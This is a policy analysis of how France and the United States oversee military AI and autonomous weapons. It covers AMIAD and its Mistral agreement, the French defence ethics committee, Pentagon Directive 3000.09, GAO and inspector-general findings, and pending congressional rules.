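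AMIAD answers to the defence minister. In January 2025 its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told members of parliament that it had 105 staff on 1 January (Theatrum Belli's *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025)). ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* gives the agency's budget as €300 million and mentions a plan to triple the staff by 2026. The ministry planned to spend more than €2 billion on defence AI overall by 2030, according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

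Some of that money paid for Asgard, a classified supercomputer at Suresnes, near Paris. The defence ministry (Ministère des Armées) ordered it in 2024 to train and specialise AI models, and described it as the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe. The French company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied it.

The ethics committee's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* describes several of AMIAD's own systems. One sorts underwater recordings so that the navy's sound analysts hear only those worth their attention. Another, DeMAIA, monitors the six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away. It is a decision-support system because the crew decides how to respond. A third translates speech on a phone with no network connection.

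AMIAD also works closer to weapons. A recruitment notice, the Ministère des Armées' *Expert IA spécialisé en traitement de données capteurs signal*, lists weapon systems among the agency's fields. In February 2026, AMIAD set up a joint laboratory for robotics and drones with ENSTA, an engineering school.

Contractors still build the weapons. The ministry's procurement agency, the DGA, is rewriting its contract clauses to make contractors accept AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). If the clauses work as intended, the ministry will be able to change a weapon's software more easily without relying on the manufacturer.

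### The agreement with Mistral

The ministry and Mistral signed their agreement on 16 December 2025. It runs for three years, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026). Mistral's models, software and engineering help are available to all the armed forces, the ministry's other services and public bodies the ministry supervises, such as the aerospace research office ONERA. AMIAD manages the agreement. The announcement did not name the models the agreement covers.

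Mistral says its products will run on French infrastructure, giving France total control of the data and the technology. It also says it will adapt models to the forces' own data. It is not public who will do the adapting, or whether the ministry may change a model afterwards without Mistral's consent. Asgard gives the ministry the computing power to make such changes. If the ministry also has the parameters and the right to change them, these are government-held models, which the US Department of Defense has so far mostly gone without.

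The ministry could do routine office work without Mistral. Since December 2024 it has run its own platform, GenIAl.intradef, on open-weight models that it regularly replaces. LeMagIT reports that the platform passed 100,000 users in late 2025. Mistral therefore has less leverage than Anthropic had when the Pentagon relied on Claude for classified work.

Mistral has published no usage limits for its research with AMIAD. Its description of the research lists robotics, automation and embedded systems (software that runs inside a device) and mentions no excluded uses (Mistral, 2026). A developer that helps an army put AI inside devices cannot offer a safeguard like OpenAI's, which restricts models to the cloud.

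The ministry uses Mistral's technology to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and "piloter" a robotic unit called Pendragon, according to Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*. The French verb can mean steering the robots or only managing the unit, which is an important difference here. Neither would by itself make Pendragon an autonomous weapon.

Mistral and the ministry have not quarrelled publicly, probably because they want the same thing. Mistral advertises the partnership as a way to ensure France's technological independence, so a veto over military use would undermine the independence it promises. People who think a private company should have no such veto would say that a supplier ought to behave this way.

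The lack of a dispute between Mistral and the ministry has also left the public with less information than Anthropic's lawsuit did. KultureGeek's *Le français Mistral AI signe avec le ministère des Armées* reports that the value of Mistral's contract is confidential. Nobody has had to explain in court what the ministry may do with the models. Mistral may have negotiated limits in private, but outsiders could not tell whether the ministry was keeping to them.

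French independence is also incomplete. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* (2026) treats reliance on American technology as a central problem for the forces' freedom of action. An American supplier could delay France's hardware or cloud services, but that would be a poor way to police one class of weapon because it would also disrupt harmless uses.

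### The 2021 opinion on autonomous weapons

The defence minister asked the committee to examine autonomous weapons in January 2020. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) divides them into two classes. The committee defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can change its own operating rules and so depart from the limits its commanders set. A partially autonomous system can identify and engage targets by itself, but only within limits of time and space and under conditions that a commander has set. The committee rejects the use, manufacture and export of the first class and accepts the second under certain conditions.

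The French committee classifies autonomous weapons differently from the Pentagon. A commander might send a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for two hours and attack any tank it recognises, with nobody approving each shot. Under Directive 3000.09, the drone is an autonomous weapon system. The committee could accept it as partially autonomous if it had suitable safeguards, but would reject it if it could enlarge the square or add lorries to its targets on its own.

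France's refusal of "fully autonomous" weapons is thus much narrower than it sounds. The forces also give up little, since an Assemblée nationale inquiry had already concluded in July 2020 that such weapons were of no operational interest to them. The government had renounced these weapons before the ethics committee reported, and the committee agreed with that decision. It argued that a weapon that rewrites its own rules would break the chain of command, could not be relied on to comply with the laws of war and would violate military ethics.

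The conditions for partially autonomous weapons are more demanding, and the committee groups them under five headings:

- **Command:** a chain of responsibility covers every mission, and only that chain may change the targets once a mission is under way.
- **Risk control:** the forces analyse the risks, validate the system before it enters service and learn from its use.
- **Compliance:** lawyers examine the weapon throughout its life.
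- **Competence:** soldiers and their superiors train to understand the system and its limits.
- **Confidence:** engineers qualify the critical functions, and the forces keep control of the hardware and software.

Under the committee's 25 detailed guidelines, one weapon may not give another a mission outside the original limits without a commander's approval, and in an emergency the commander must explicitly approve any new limits. The committee also suggests keeping machine learning offline, so that a weapon does not continue learning during a mission. But the guidelines set no maximum search area or duration. A commander could comply with a search area one kilometre square or 100 kilometres square, although the risk to civilians would be very different.

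The 2021 opinion leaves out decision-support systems. In its later *Avis*, the committee took up military AI more generally and held that the decision to accept or refuse a risk must remain with humans. It also called for tools robust enough to offer reliable "reflex solutions" when a commander is mentally overloaded. These aims are in tension, because an overloaded commander is less able to notice that the software is wrong.

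### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the Act provides no outside scrutiny of them. The exclusion applies to ministries and companies alike, whether or not the system has been modified. The committee's *Avis* traces the exclusion to the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and to the precedence of international law in military matters.

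The word "exclusively" determines where the Act applies when civil and military users share a model. Civil ministries have their own arrangement with Mistral. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) sets up a trial of the company's Mistral Medium model across several of them. If AMIAD took a copy of the same model for defence work alone, the Act would still apply to the civil ministries' systems but not to AMIAD's. Mistral would also keep its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model on the civil market, including technical documentation.

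A civil regulator could therefore learn something about the original model, but the Act would give it no right to examine the version that AMIAD had retrained on sonar recordings, or to ask what AMIAD had connected that version to. If the ministry then gave the retrained model to the police for criminal investigations, the Act would apply to that use. The gendarmerie is an awkward case because it is one of France's armed forces but does a great deal of ordinary policing. The law that applies to its software should depend on the task.

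The ethics committee approves of the exclusion and worries more about the rest of the Act. It fears that a 257-page regulation will hold back European industry until French forces can choose only "l'IA des autres", other people's AI. It also warns against letting civil rules spread from the ministry's office software into operations. The worry about industry is reasonable, but the committee offers little support here for more outside scrutiny.

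The exclusion means the EU will not regulate France's military AI, but France can still do so under its own law.

### Who could stop a French weapon

The three French bodies best placed to examine AMIAD's work differ on the earlier tests of access, competence, independence and power to stop a project.

| Test | Defence Ethics Committee | Parliament | Cour des comptes, the national audit court |
|---|---|---|---|
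| Access | Classified files, but not the conduct of operations | Hearings and budgets; limited access to defence secrets | The ministry's accounts and records |
| Competence | Military, legal and scientific | General, with its own science office | Public spending and management |
| Independence | The minister appoints every member | Independent of the forces, though a majority may back the government | Independent of the ministry |
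| Power to stop a weapon | None | Can refuse money or pass a law | None; it can recommend, publish and penalise serious financial faults |

The committee's founding rules are in the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019). It has 18 members, who serve for three years and can be reappointed once. The chief of the defence staff proposes four of them, and the heads of procurement and administration propose two each. Only the president must come from outside the ministry's active staff. The members appointed in March 2023 included the DGA's adviser on finance, law and ethics, so an official from the agency that buys the weapons was helping to judge the ethics of using AI in them.

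The committee's members can see any classified information their work requires, which is more than Anthropic or Microsoft could see of their customers' operations. They cannot take up questions directly linked to the conduct of operations, so they could not investigate a French strike like the American one on the school in Minab. The committee can choose its own subjects within its remit, but its opinions go to the minister, who decides whether to publish them.

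The committee's president, Bernard Pêcheur, told members of parliament that the ministry had published all seven opinions the committee had delivered by December 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2025). He said the committee's job was to explain ethical problems, offer options and help the forces stay superior while keeping their values, and that the minister had not created it to punish faults.

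The ethics committee's advice is not binding. After the 2021 opinion, the ministry said it would study the text carefully, and EGE's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a business-school report, still describes the committee's distinction as the French position. Because the committee is close to the minister, it may well influence designs that an outsider would never see, but it could not stop a later minister from dropping the conditions.

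The ministry also conducts the legal review of new weapons itself. The committee notes that a weapon already in service needs another review if new technology changes its functions enough to put the earlier legal opinion in doubt. The ministry can retrain its models at any time, and no outside body checks whether a change was big enough to require a new review.

The audit court can demand documents from the ministry, and its magistrates do not depend on the defence minister for their posts. Its work covers defence, including a report on the ministry's efforts from 2017 to 2024 to anticipate future wars. It could find out what AMIAD paid Mistral and whether the products worked. Testing whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor, however, requires engineers and a test range.

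Only parliament could block a weapon, by refusing the money or changing the law. It has examined the subject in the 2020 inquiry, in its hearings with Rondepierre and Pêcheur, and in a Senate committee report on drones and AI published in July 2026 (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*). This scrutiny gives some support to the case for public capability, because the head of a state agency has to answer to elected members in a way that a private supplier's chief executive usually does not.

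Members have so far used these powers mostly to ask questions and fund the work. In April 2026 the National Assembly adopted *Amendement n° 450* (Pouzyreff and Vignon, 2026), which calls for AI throughout the forces, up to and including decision support. During work on the same bill it rejected *Amendement n° 731 (Rect)* (Cormier-Bouligeon, 2026), which would have required the government to account to parliament every year for AI used in command. The rejected text also earmarked €500 million and favoured French suppliers, so members may have voted against it for other reasons.

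A French law giving an outside inspector power over weapons might also face a constitutional objection. Since 2014 the Constitutional Council has recognised a principle that the state must be free to use its armed forces. The ethics committee cites this principle against weapons that could escape their commanders' control, but a government could also cite it against an inspector. The cases Pêcheur described to parliament concerned soldiers' rights and working hours, so they do not establish whether the principle would rule out such an inspector. An inspector who tested weapons before the ministry bought them would probably be easier to defend than one who could stop their use during a war.

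## The Pentagon's own reviews of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has a stricter procedure for autonomous weapons than France, where a minister can ignore the ethics committee's advice. Under the current directive, 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), any one of three senior officials can block a weapon. Everyone who signs works for the department, so the procedure is a check only if these officials are willing to say no and the testers and lawyers below them can supply good evidence.

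### One drone's route through Directive 3000.09

Suppose the US Army wants the tank-hunting drone that the French committee could have accepted, which chooses its own targets within a ten-kilometre square.

The Army first has to classify the drone. Under the directive, it is an autonomous weapon system, and it would still be one if it had a button for calling off an attack, though it would then count as "operator-supervised". It would be semi-autonomous only if an operator had already picked its targets, either individually or as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The drone is therefore semi-autonomous if a soldier marks one column on a screen and sends the drone after it, but the same drone with the same software is autonomous if the soldier sends it after any T-72 in the square.

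Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, the approval by top officials that other autonomous weapons need twice. Three kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt:

- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment and an operator can stop them;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, under the same two conditions;
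- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link.

The tank-hunting drone fits none of these because it searches for targets. The Army could not avoid the review by adding a mode in which a soldier picks each target, since a weapon with any autonomous mode loses the semi-autonomous exemption. But the Army makes the first decision about which category applies. Officials should document why a weapon is exempt, and a departmental working group will advise a service that asks, but nobody outside the department has to check the decision.

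Before formal development, the drone needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over its limits, holds the research and engineering post. The three officials review the drone's design and plans to verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. The drone must also stop or ask for new instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended, for example because the wind has carried it out of the square.

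Formal development starts only after engineers have matured the technology and reviewed a preliminary design. The Army could therefore build and fly an early prototype without any of these approvals.

Next, engineers check the hardware and software against the design, and testers then try the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to fool it. For a tank-hunting drone, the tests would include camouflage nets, decoys and tractors that it might mistake for tanks. The tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves. This requirement is sensible, but it means that a drone in service a year later may be running different software from the version officials approved.

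After a software change, the Army must test that critical safety features still work. It needs a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Adding lorries to the target list would probably require a new review. Retraining the software on new pictures of tanks might not, although it could change which other vehicles the drone mistakes for tanks.

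The Army must also arrange a weapons review, in which lawyers, in coordination with the department's general counsel, examine whether the drone is consistent with domestic and international law. The officials need a preliminary review before development and a complete one before fielding.

The policy under secretary and the vice chairman then sign a second time, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in Michael's place. They now need demonstrations and test results rather than just plans, as well as a system for monitoring the drone in service. If they don't approve, the directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system."

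In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior reviews, and with them all six signatures. The directive does not define urgency or make a waiver expire. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. But the separate duties to test the drone and review its legality still apply, and a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

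| Stage | Who decides | What they decide about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The Army, with the working group's advice if it asks | Whether the drone needs senior review |
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman | Whether the design and plans are good enough |
| Testing | The Army; the department's test office for major or designated programmes | Whether the drone works against a realistic enemy |
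| Weapons review | The Army, in coordination with the general counsel | Whether the drone is lawful |
| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman | Whether the finished drone may enter service |
| Waiver | Deputy defence secretary | Whether to skip both senior reviews |

Nobody outside the department signs at any stage. Even the working group's members represent the department's own offices and must be federal employees or active-duty service members. The Senate confirms the senior officials' appointments but has no part in approving the drone.

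The department has announced no revision of the directive in 2026, though Tan argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update. The department can change the requirements for the reviews without revising the directive, because the officials must check a weapon's AI against the department's separate Responsible AI strategy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the January 2026 memo in which Hegseth attacked suppliers' usage limits also clarified the meaning of Responsible AI, which now includes using models without those limits.

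### Testers, lawyers and an unused review

The Pentagon's revised directive added ethical principles but did not ban any weapons. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) saw it as permission to go ahead with autonomous weapons. That is a fair reading, and the department never promised a ban. A demanding approval process could still stop bad weapons if officials use it.

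The Pentagon issued its original directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. In 2019, according to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the directive's senior review. The services may have had no interest in building weapons that needed the review, or they may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. The statement predates the current generation of drones.

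The officials also rely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and approves the test plans of major programmes and others designated for the office's oversight. A cheap drone might fall into neither category, in which case the Army would approve its own test plan. In a memorandum of May 2025, Hegseth cut the office by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, saying much of its work was redundant. The services still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders now examine them.

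GAO has found a different weakness in the department's testing policies. The policies for the purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely lack practices that leading companies use, such as involving testers early and testing again as the design changes, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. GAO objected partly because this slows the department. If testers find in the first month that a drone attacks tractors, the Army doesn't have to redesign a finished weapon. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

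The Intercept (2026) reports that Hegseth has also fired the military's top lawyers, who advise its leaders on the law of armed conflict. The lawyers who examine the next drone know that he is prepared to dismiss their superiors, which may make it harder for them to give him unfavorable findings. Nothing suggests that the firings have changed the outcome of a weapons review.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

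GAO's October 2026 report is the best recent evidence of how the Pentagon applies its own rules on AI, but its survey was small. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February. GAO selected ten parts of the department and asked each about one project, and ten officials answered. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and tools for tactical decisions.

The questions concerned six "tenets" of Responsible AI from a 2021 department memo, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Most of the officials said their teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in an NPR report carried by KJZZ that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the less favourable answers.

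Those answers are easy to over-interpret. The six teams that had identified operational risks may have been doing their job, and the rest may have safe projects or may not have looked. The three officials who did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment did not say "no", but their answer is worrying because they were involved in building the systems. Reports of the survey also differ on the four officials whose requirements did not match the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that they said no requirement matched, which is a stronger claim than a general lack of alignment.

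Ten answers also cannot support a percentage for the whole department. If GAO had drawn the projects at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%. It did not, so even that range may be wrong. The answers are self-reports, and an official can describe a monitoring plan that nobody follows or be unaware of one that exists. Officials have more reason to praise their projects than to criticise them, so the unfavourable answers are more believable. No survey answer can show whether target-recognition software confuses a tank with a tractor. The survey covered the tenets rather than Directive 3000.09, so it does not show whether any of the ten projects went through a senior review.

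The findings about staff and meetings are firmer because they don't depend on how ten people judged their own work. The Responsible AI Division, part of the office of the chief digital and AI officer, has three of its ten posts filled. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council in which parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had run into difficulties that joint discussion could have eased.

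In August 2025 the department also had the chief digital and AI officer report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy defence secretary. Michael therefore now oversees the development of the department's technology and the office that is supposed to keep its AI responsible, and he gives one of the three signatures that an autonomous weapon needs before development. Even if he does all three jobs honestly, he is not an independent judge of the weapon.

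### What the department learns after a strike

However well the Army tests its drone, some mistakes will appear only in use. Somebody has to notice that the drone destroyed a school bus instead of a tank, work out why, and tell the engineers. In 2022 the department adopted a plan to get better at this, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) examined the results in May 2026 and found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. It had set up a centre of expertise on protecting civilians, hired specialists and nearly finished a shared database. Then the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted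 as if he had. They stopped funding the database, reassigned or lost many of the specialists, and let the steering committee lapse. The department had not fully met any of the objectives by the deadline.

The report covers the people and records that would help reveal a pattern of mistaken attacks, though it is not about AI or autonomous weapons. On the day the report became public, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the department could have used the database to do this.

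The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with a policy on civilian harm that federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the plan was needed, and the recommendation remained unresolved. The same under secretary receives every request for a senior review under Directive 3000.09 and signs at both stages of the review.

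People disagree about how far to trust the inspector general. The administration dismissed the previous one, and according to Just Security, his successor's earlier ties to the administration have raised doubts about the office's independence. But Just Security also found that many of the report's findings matched outside research. A former head of harm assessments at the department's own centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. If he is right, the situation is worse than the report describes, so its criticisms are probably a minimum.

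### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth has a good case for speed, at least in defending American bases against drones. Unauthorised drones have been flying over the bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. A commander with a working jammer gains nothing by waiting for permission to switch it on, especially if another service has already approved the same jammer for the same purpose.

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to shorten these approvals for counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov describes its main changes to the reviews:

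- Lawyers should complete a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Officials must use clearances and test results from other services or agencies to speed up their own approvals.
- If testing points to a low or manageable risk, they issue an interim or conditional approval while others finish the paperwork.

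Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's work against small drones. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version, dated 5 November, removes references to a deputy general counsel for uncrewed systems, who was to provide legal support and help coordinate a review before fielding. The task force's own legal adviser now passes completed legal reviews to the general counsel. The reported corrections do not change the 10-day target. Officials must also record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

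Ten days may be enough for a jammer that lawyers have seen before, and the period starts only when they have the information. The rule on repeated safety reviews is a bigger problem if the weapon contains AI. If engineers retrain the software that distinguishes hostile drones from friendly aircraft, they may regard the change as routine maintenance. Testing would show whether it has created a new risk, but the service may not repeat the safety review until somebody has decided that there is one. The directive also requires changes to be tested, which should catch some of these cases.

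The memo also gives reviewers more reason to approve than to refuse. An official who refuses must write an explanation and record a risk of inaction, but the published accounts describe no matching requirement for an official who approves too quickly. This matters more for counter-drone weapons than for the tank-hunter. Many counter-drone weapons target equipment, defend bases and operate under a person's supervision, so they never need a senior review and are checked mainly through the safety and legal reviews.

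Hegseth applies the same reasoning to military AI in general. In a January speech at SpaceX, he said that moving too slowly is a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment" and called staffing and committee cycles that take months or years unacceptable. In September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. That month, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that the agencies in question had put speed and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

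Owen Daniels of Georgetown University answers Hegseth better by arguing that responsible AI and operationally effective AI are the same thing. Soldiers who don't know when a system fails will either misuse it or not use it. GAO takes a similar view, and so did the department when it adopted Responsible AI partly to get AI into use faster. Hegseth's argument works well against having five services each review the same jammer. It does not justify halving the test office, because the remaining staff must either take longer to do the same work or do less of it.

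### What a person's approval shows

The directive applies these procedures only to weapon systems, which probably excludes targeting software such as Maven. Software that helps to choose a thousand targets in a day would need none of the six signatures from senior officials that the tank-hunting drone would need. The usual justification is that a person approves every target the software suggests.

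Witnesses questioned that justification on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She argued that the person pressing the button may lack the time, information or ability to challenge the software. She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

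The school in Minab illustrates the problem with information. It stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it from the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. If a list labelled the building as part of the naval base, an officer could study the entry carefully and still approve it, because nothing on the screen would contradict the label. With another hour and an internet connection, the officer might find the school's website. We don't know whether anything like this happened. More than 120 House Democrats asked the department in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and the department had not released its investigation by the time of the hearing.

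Approval records also can't show whether an officer actually reviewed the recommendations. The log shows 100 human approvals whether he clicked through 100 recommendations without reading them or studied 100 sound ones and agreed with each. Mysyshyn wants tests under realistic time pressure that also examine whether operators can interrupt the system. Testers could plant known errors among the recommendations in an exercise and count how many the officers catch at wartime speed.

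Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that it is a mistake to concentrate on the degree of autonomy. He would ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. When a system relies on statistical inference, a small change in the input can produce a very different output, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why. On this view, a heavily tested drone that attacks only tanks could be easier to control than a language model that ranks targets for a person to approve.

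Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against blaming the software for everything. If commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the system works within that rule, and a conscientious officer may approve the strike. AI can also help verify intelligence and spot changes in satellite images, which might have been useful at Minab. Feldstein wants to know whether the Pentagon checks how accurate its thousands of strikes were. Without that information, neither side can show whether human approval catches many errors.

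### Why GAO cannot stop a weapon

The officials whose approval a weapon needs under Directive 3000.09 can stop it, but they serve under the defence secretary, who wants it quickly. The test office, the general counsel and the Responsible AI Division are also inside the department. So is the inspector general, who has more independence by law but whose recommendations the department can leave unresolved.

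GAO works for Congress, so Hegseth cannot cut its staff or dismiss its head. That makes it the closest thing to a third-party check in this procedure, and through its survey it obtained answers that the department had not volunteered. But GAO can only make recommendations, and the department can agree to them and then do nothing for years.

In March 2022 GAO examined the department's AI strategies and its list of AI projects, which left out classified work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. In October 2026 the department agreed to two new recommendations, on the council's charter and the division's staffing, but two older ones were still open. Under those, the department would specify which organisations handle particular duties in AI collaboration, and set an owner and a timeline for identifying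 its AI workforce. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out the older recommendations.

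## What Congress can require and enforce

GAO can only recommend, but Congress can turn a recommendation into law. It usually does so in the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and authorizes programmes. Separate appropriations acts supply the money. The defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 but not a statute.

### Duties already in law

Recent authorization acts require the Department of Defense to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09 or waives a senior review. The department must also send a yearly report, which the news site DefenseScoop said, before the bill passed, would cover "approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapon systems". According to the Institute for Law & AI, the fiscal 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, including an order to develop a standard way to assess the models the department uses.

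The duties to notify and report do not require the department to get Congress's consent. If the department waived the senior review for the Army's tank-hunting drone, the committees would learn of the waiver and could ask about it, but they could not reverse it by objecting.

A late or missing report carries no known automatic penalty. A committee chair can write to the secretary, call officials to a hearing or issue a subpoena, and Congress can add a penalty to the next year's bill, but the weapon stays in service in the meantime.

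The Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 act, *S. 4784* (2026), includes a firmer method, which is to limit an official's travel money until a condition is met. One section would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until a briefing on a project at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre. Two others would limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, the post that Emil Michael holds. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds many such restrictions in the Senate draft. Limiting an official's travel seems petty, but nobody has to prove misconduct first. None of the draft's section headings ties such a limit to a report on autonomous weapons.

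The duty to report changes to Directive 3000.09 may already matter. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to provide an updated directive within 90 days, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. The deadline fell on 3 September, and the department has announced no revision. It may have missed the date, sent the White House a draft, or changed the directive and told only the committees. The public cannot tell which, because the law requires the department to notify Congress of a change but not to publish it.

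### The Senate committee's rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. The text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would write the directive's review process into law and add requirements for the weapons themselves:

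- operators can supervise the system, intervene and shut it down;
- a fail-safe lets them take manual control;
- the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the department keeps a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

These features give some meaning to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive never clearly defined. A tank-hunting drone that kept no record of its target choices would break the rules however "appropriate" was interpreted. But the reported requirements set no limit on how long or how far the drone may search. The committee largely endorsed such weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

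Parts of the Reed-Coons bill go further than the directive. As introduced, the bill requires a review before prototyping, which the directive does not (U.S. Senate, 2026). It also covers any "artificial intelligence capability" and mentions analysts as well as commanders and operators, so it could apply to targeting software such as Maven. However, the bill would assign the early review to Michael's office and makes it "subject to" another subsection, wording that often signals an exception. According to an automated summary by PolicyRisk, the committee's draft keeps a requirement for testing and oversight rules before prototyping.

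The draft would also prohibit the department from using AI or autonomy to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", or to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Two of these prohibitions cover the same subjects as Anthropic's limits. The one on lethal force is much looser than Anthropic's, because an autonomous weapon that passed the department's reviews would presumably satisfy it. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

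### Senator Kelly's amendment

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy combat pilot, contributed the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. His stand-alone bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would also bar any autonomous weapon from entering service unless the department's test director certifies that it allows for that responsibility and that tests have verified it is secure, safe and reliable. As part of the tests, an independent team would try to jam, deceive or manipulate the weapon.

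The Arms Control Association says the committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's bill but does not mention the certification among them. The draft does make the test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against a realistic enemy. Hegseth has already halved that office's staff, and the department's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Congress would have to refuse the cut for the tests to be of much use.

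Kelly's amendment would only partly override Trump's order to update the directive, although O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that it would effectively override it. A new directive could not drop a standard that Congress had put into law, but the tank-hunting drone can meet the present standard without anyone approving each shot.

### What the House proposed

The House committee's version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and an update of the policy on AI and autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. An order to update the policy makes the department revise it but lets the department decide much of the content.

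Representative Tokuda's draft amendment, published by the House Armed Services Committee, shows how a waiver could work. The secretary could waive the amendment's main requirement by sending Congress a report explaining the scenario, the reason for the waiver, and how the department would monitor the weapon and limit errors. It is unconfirmed whether the committee adopted the amendment.

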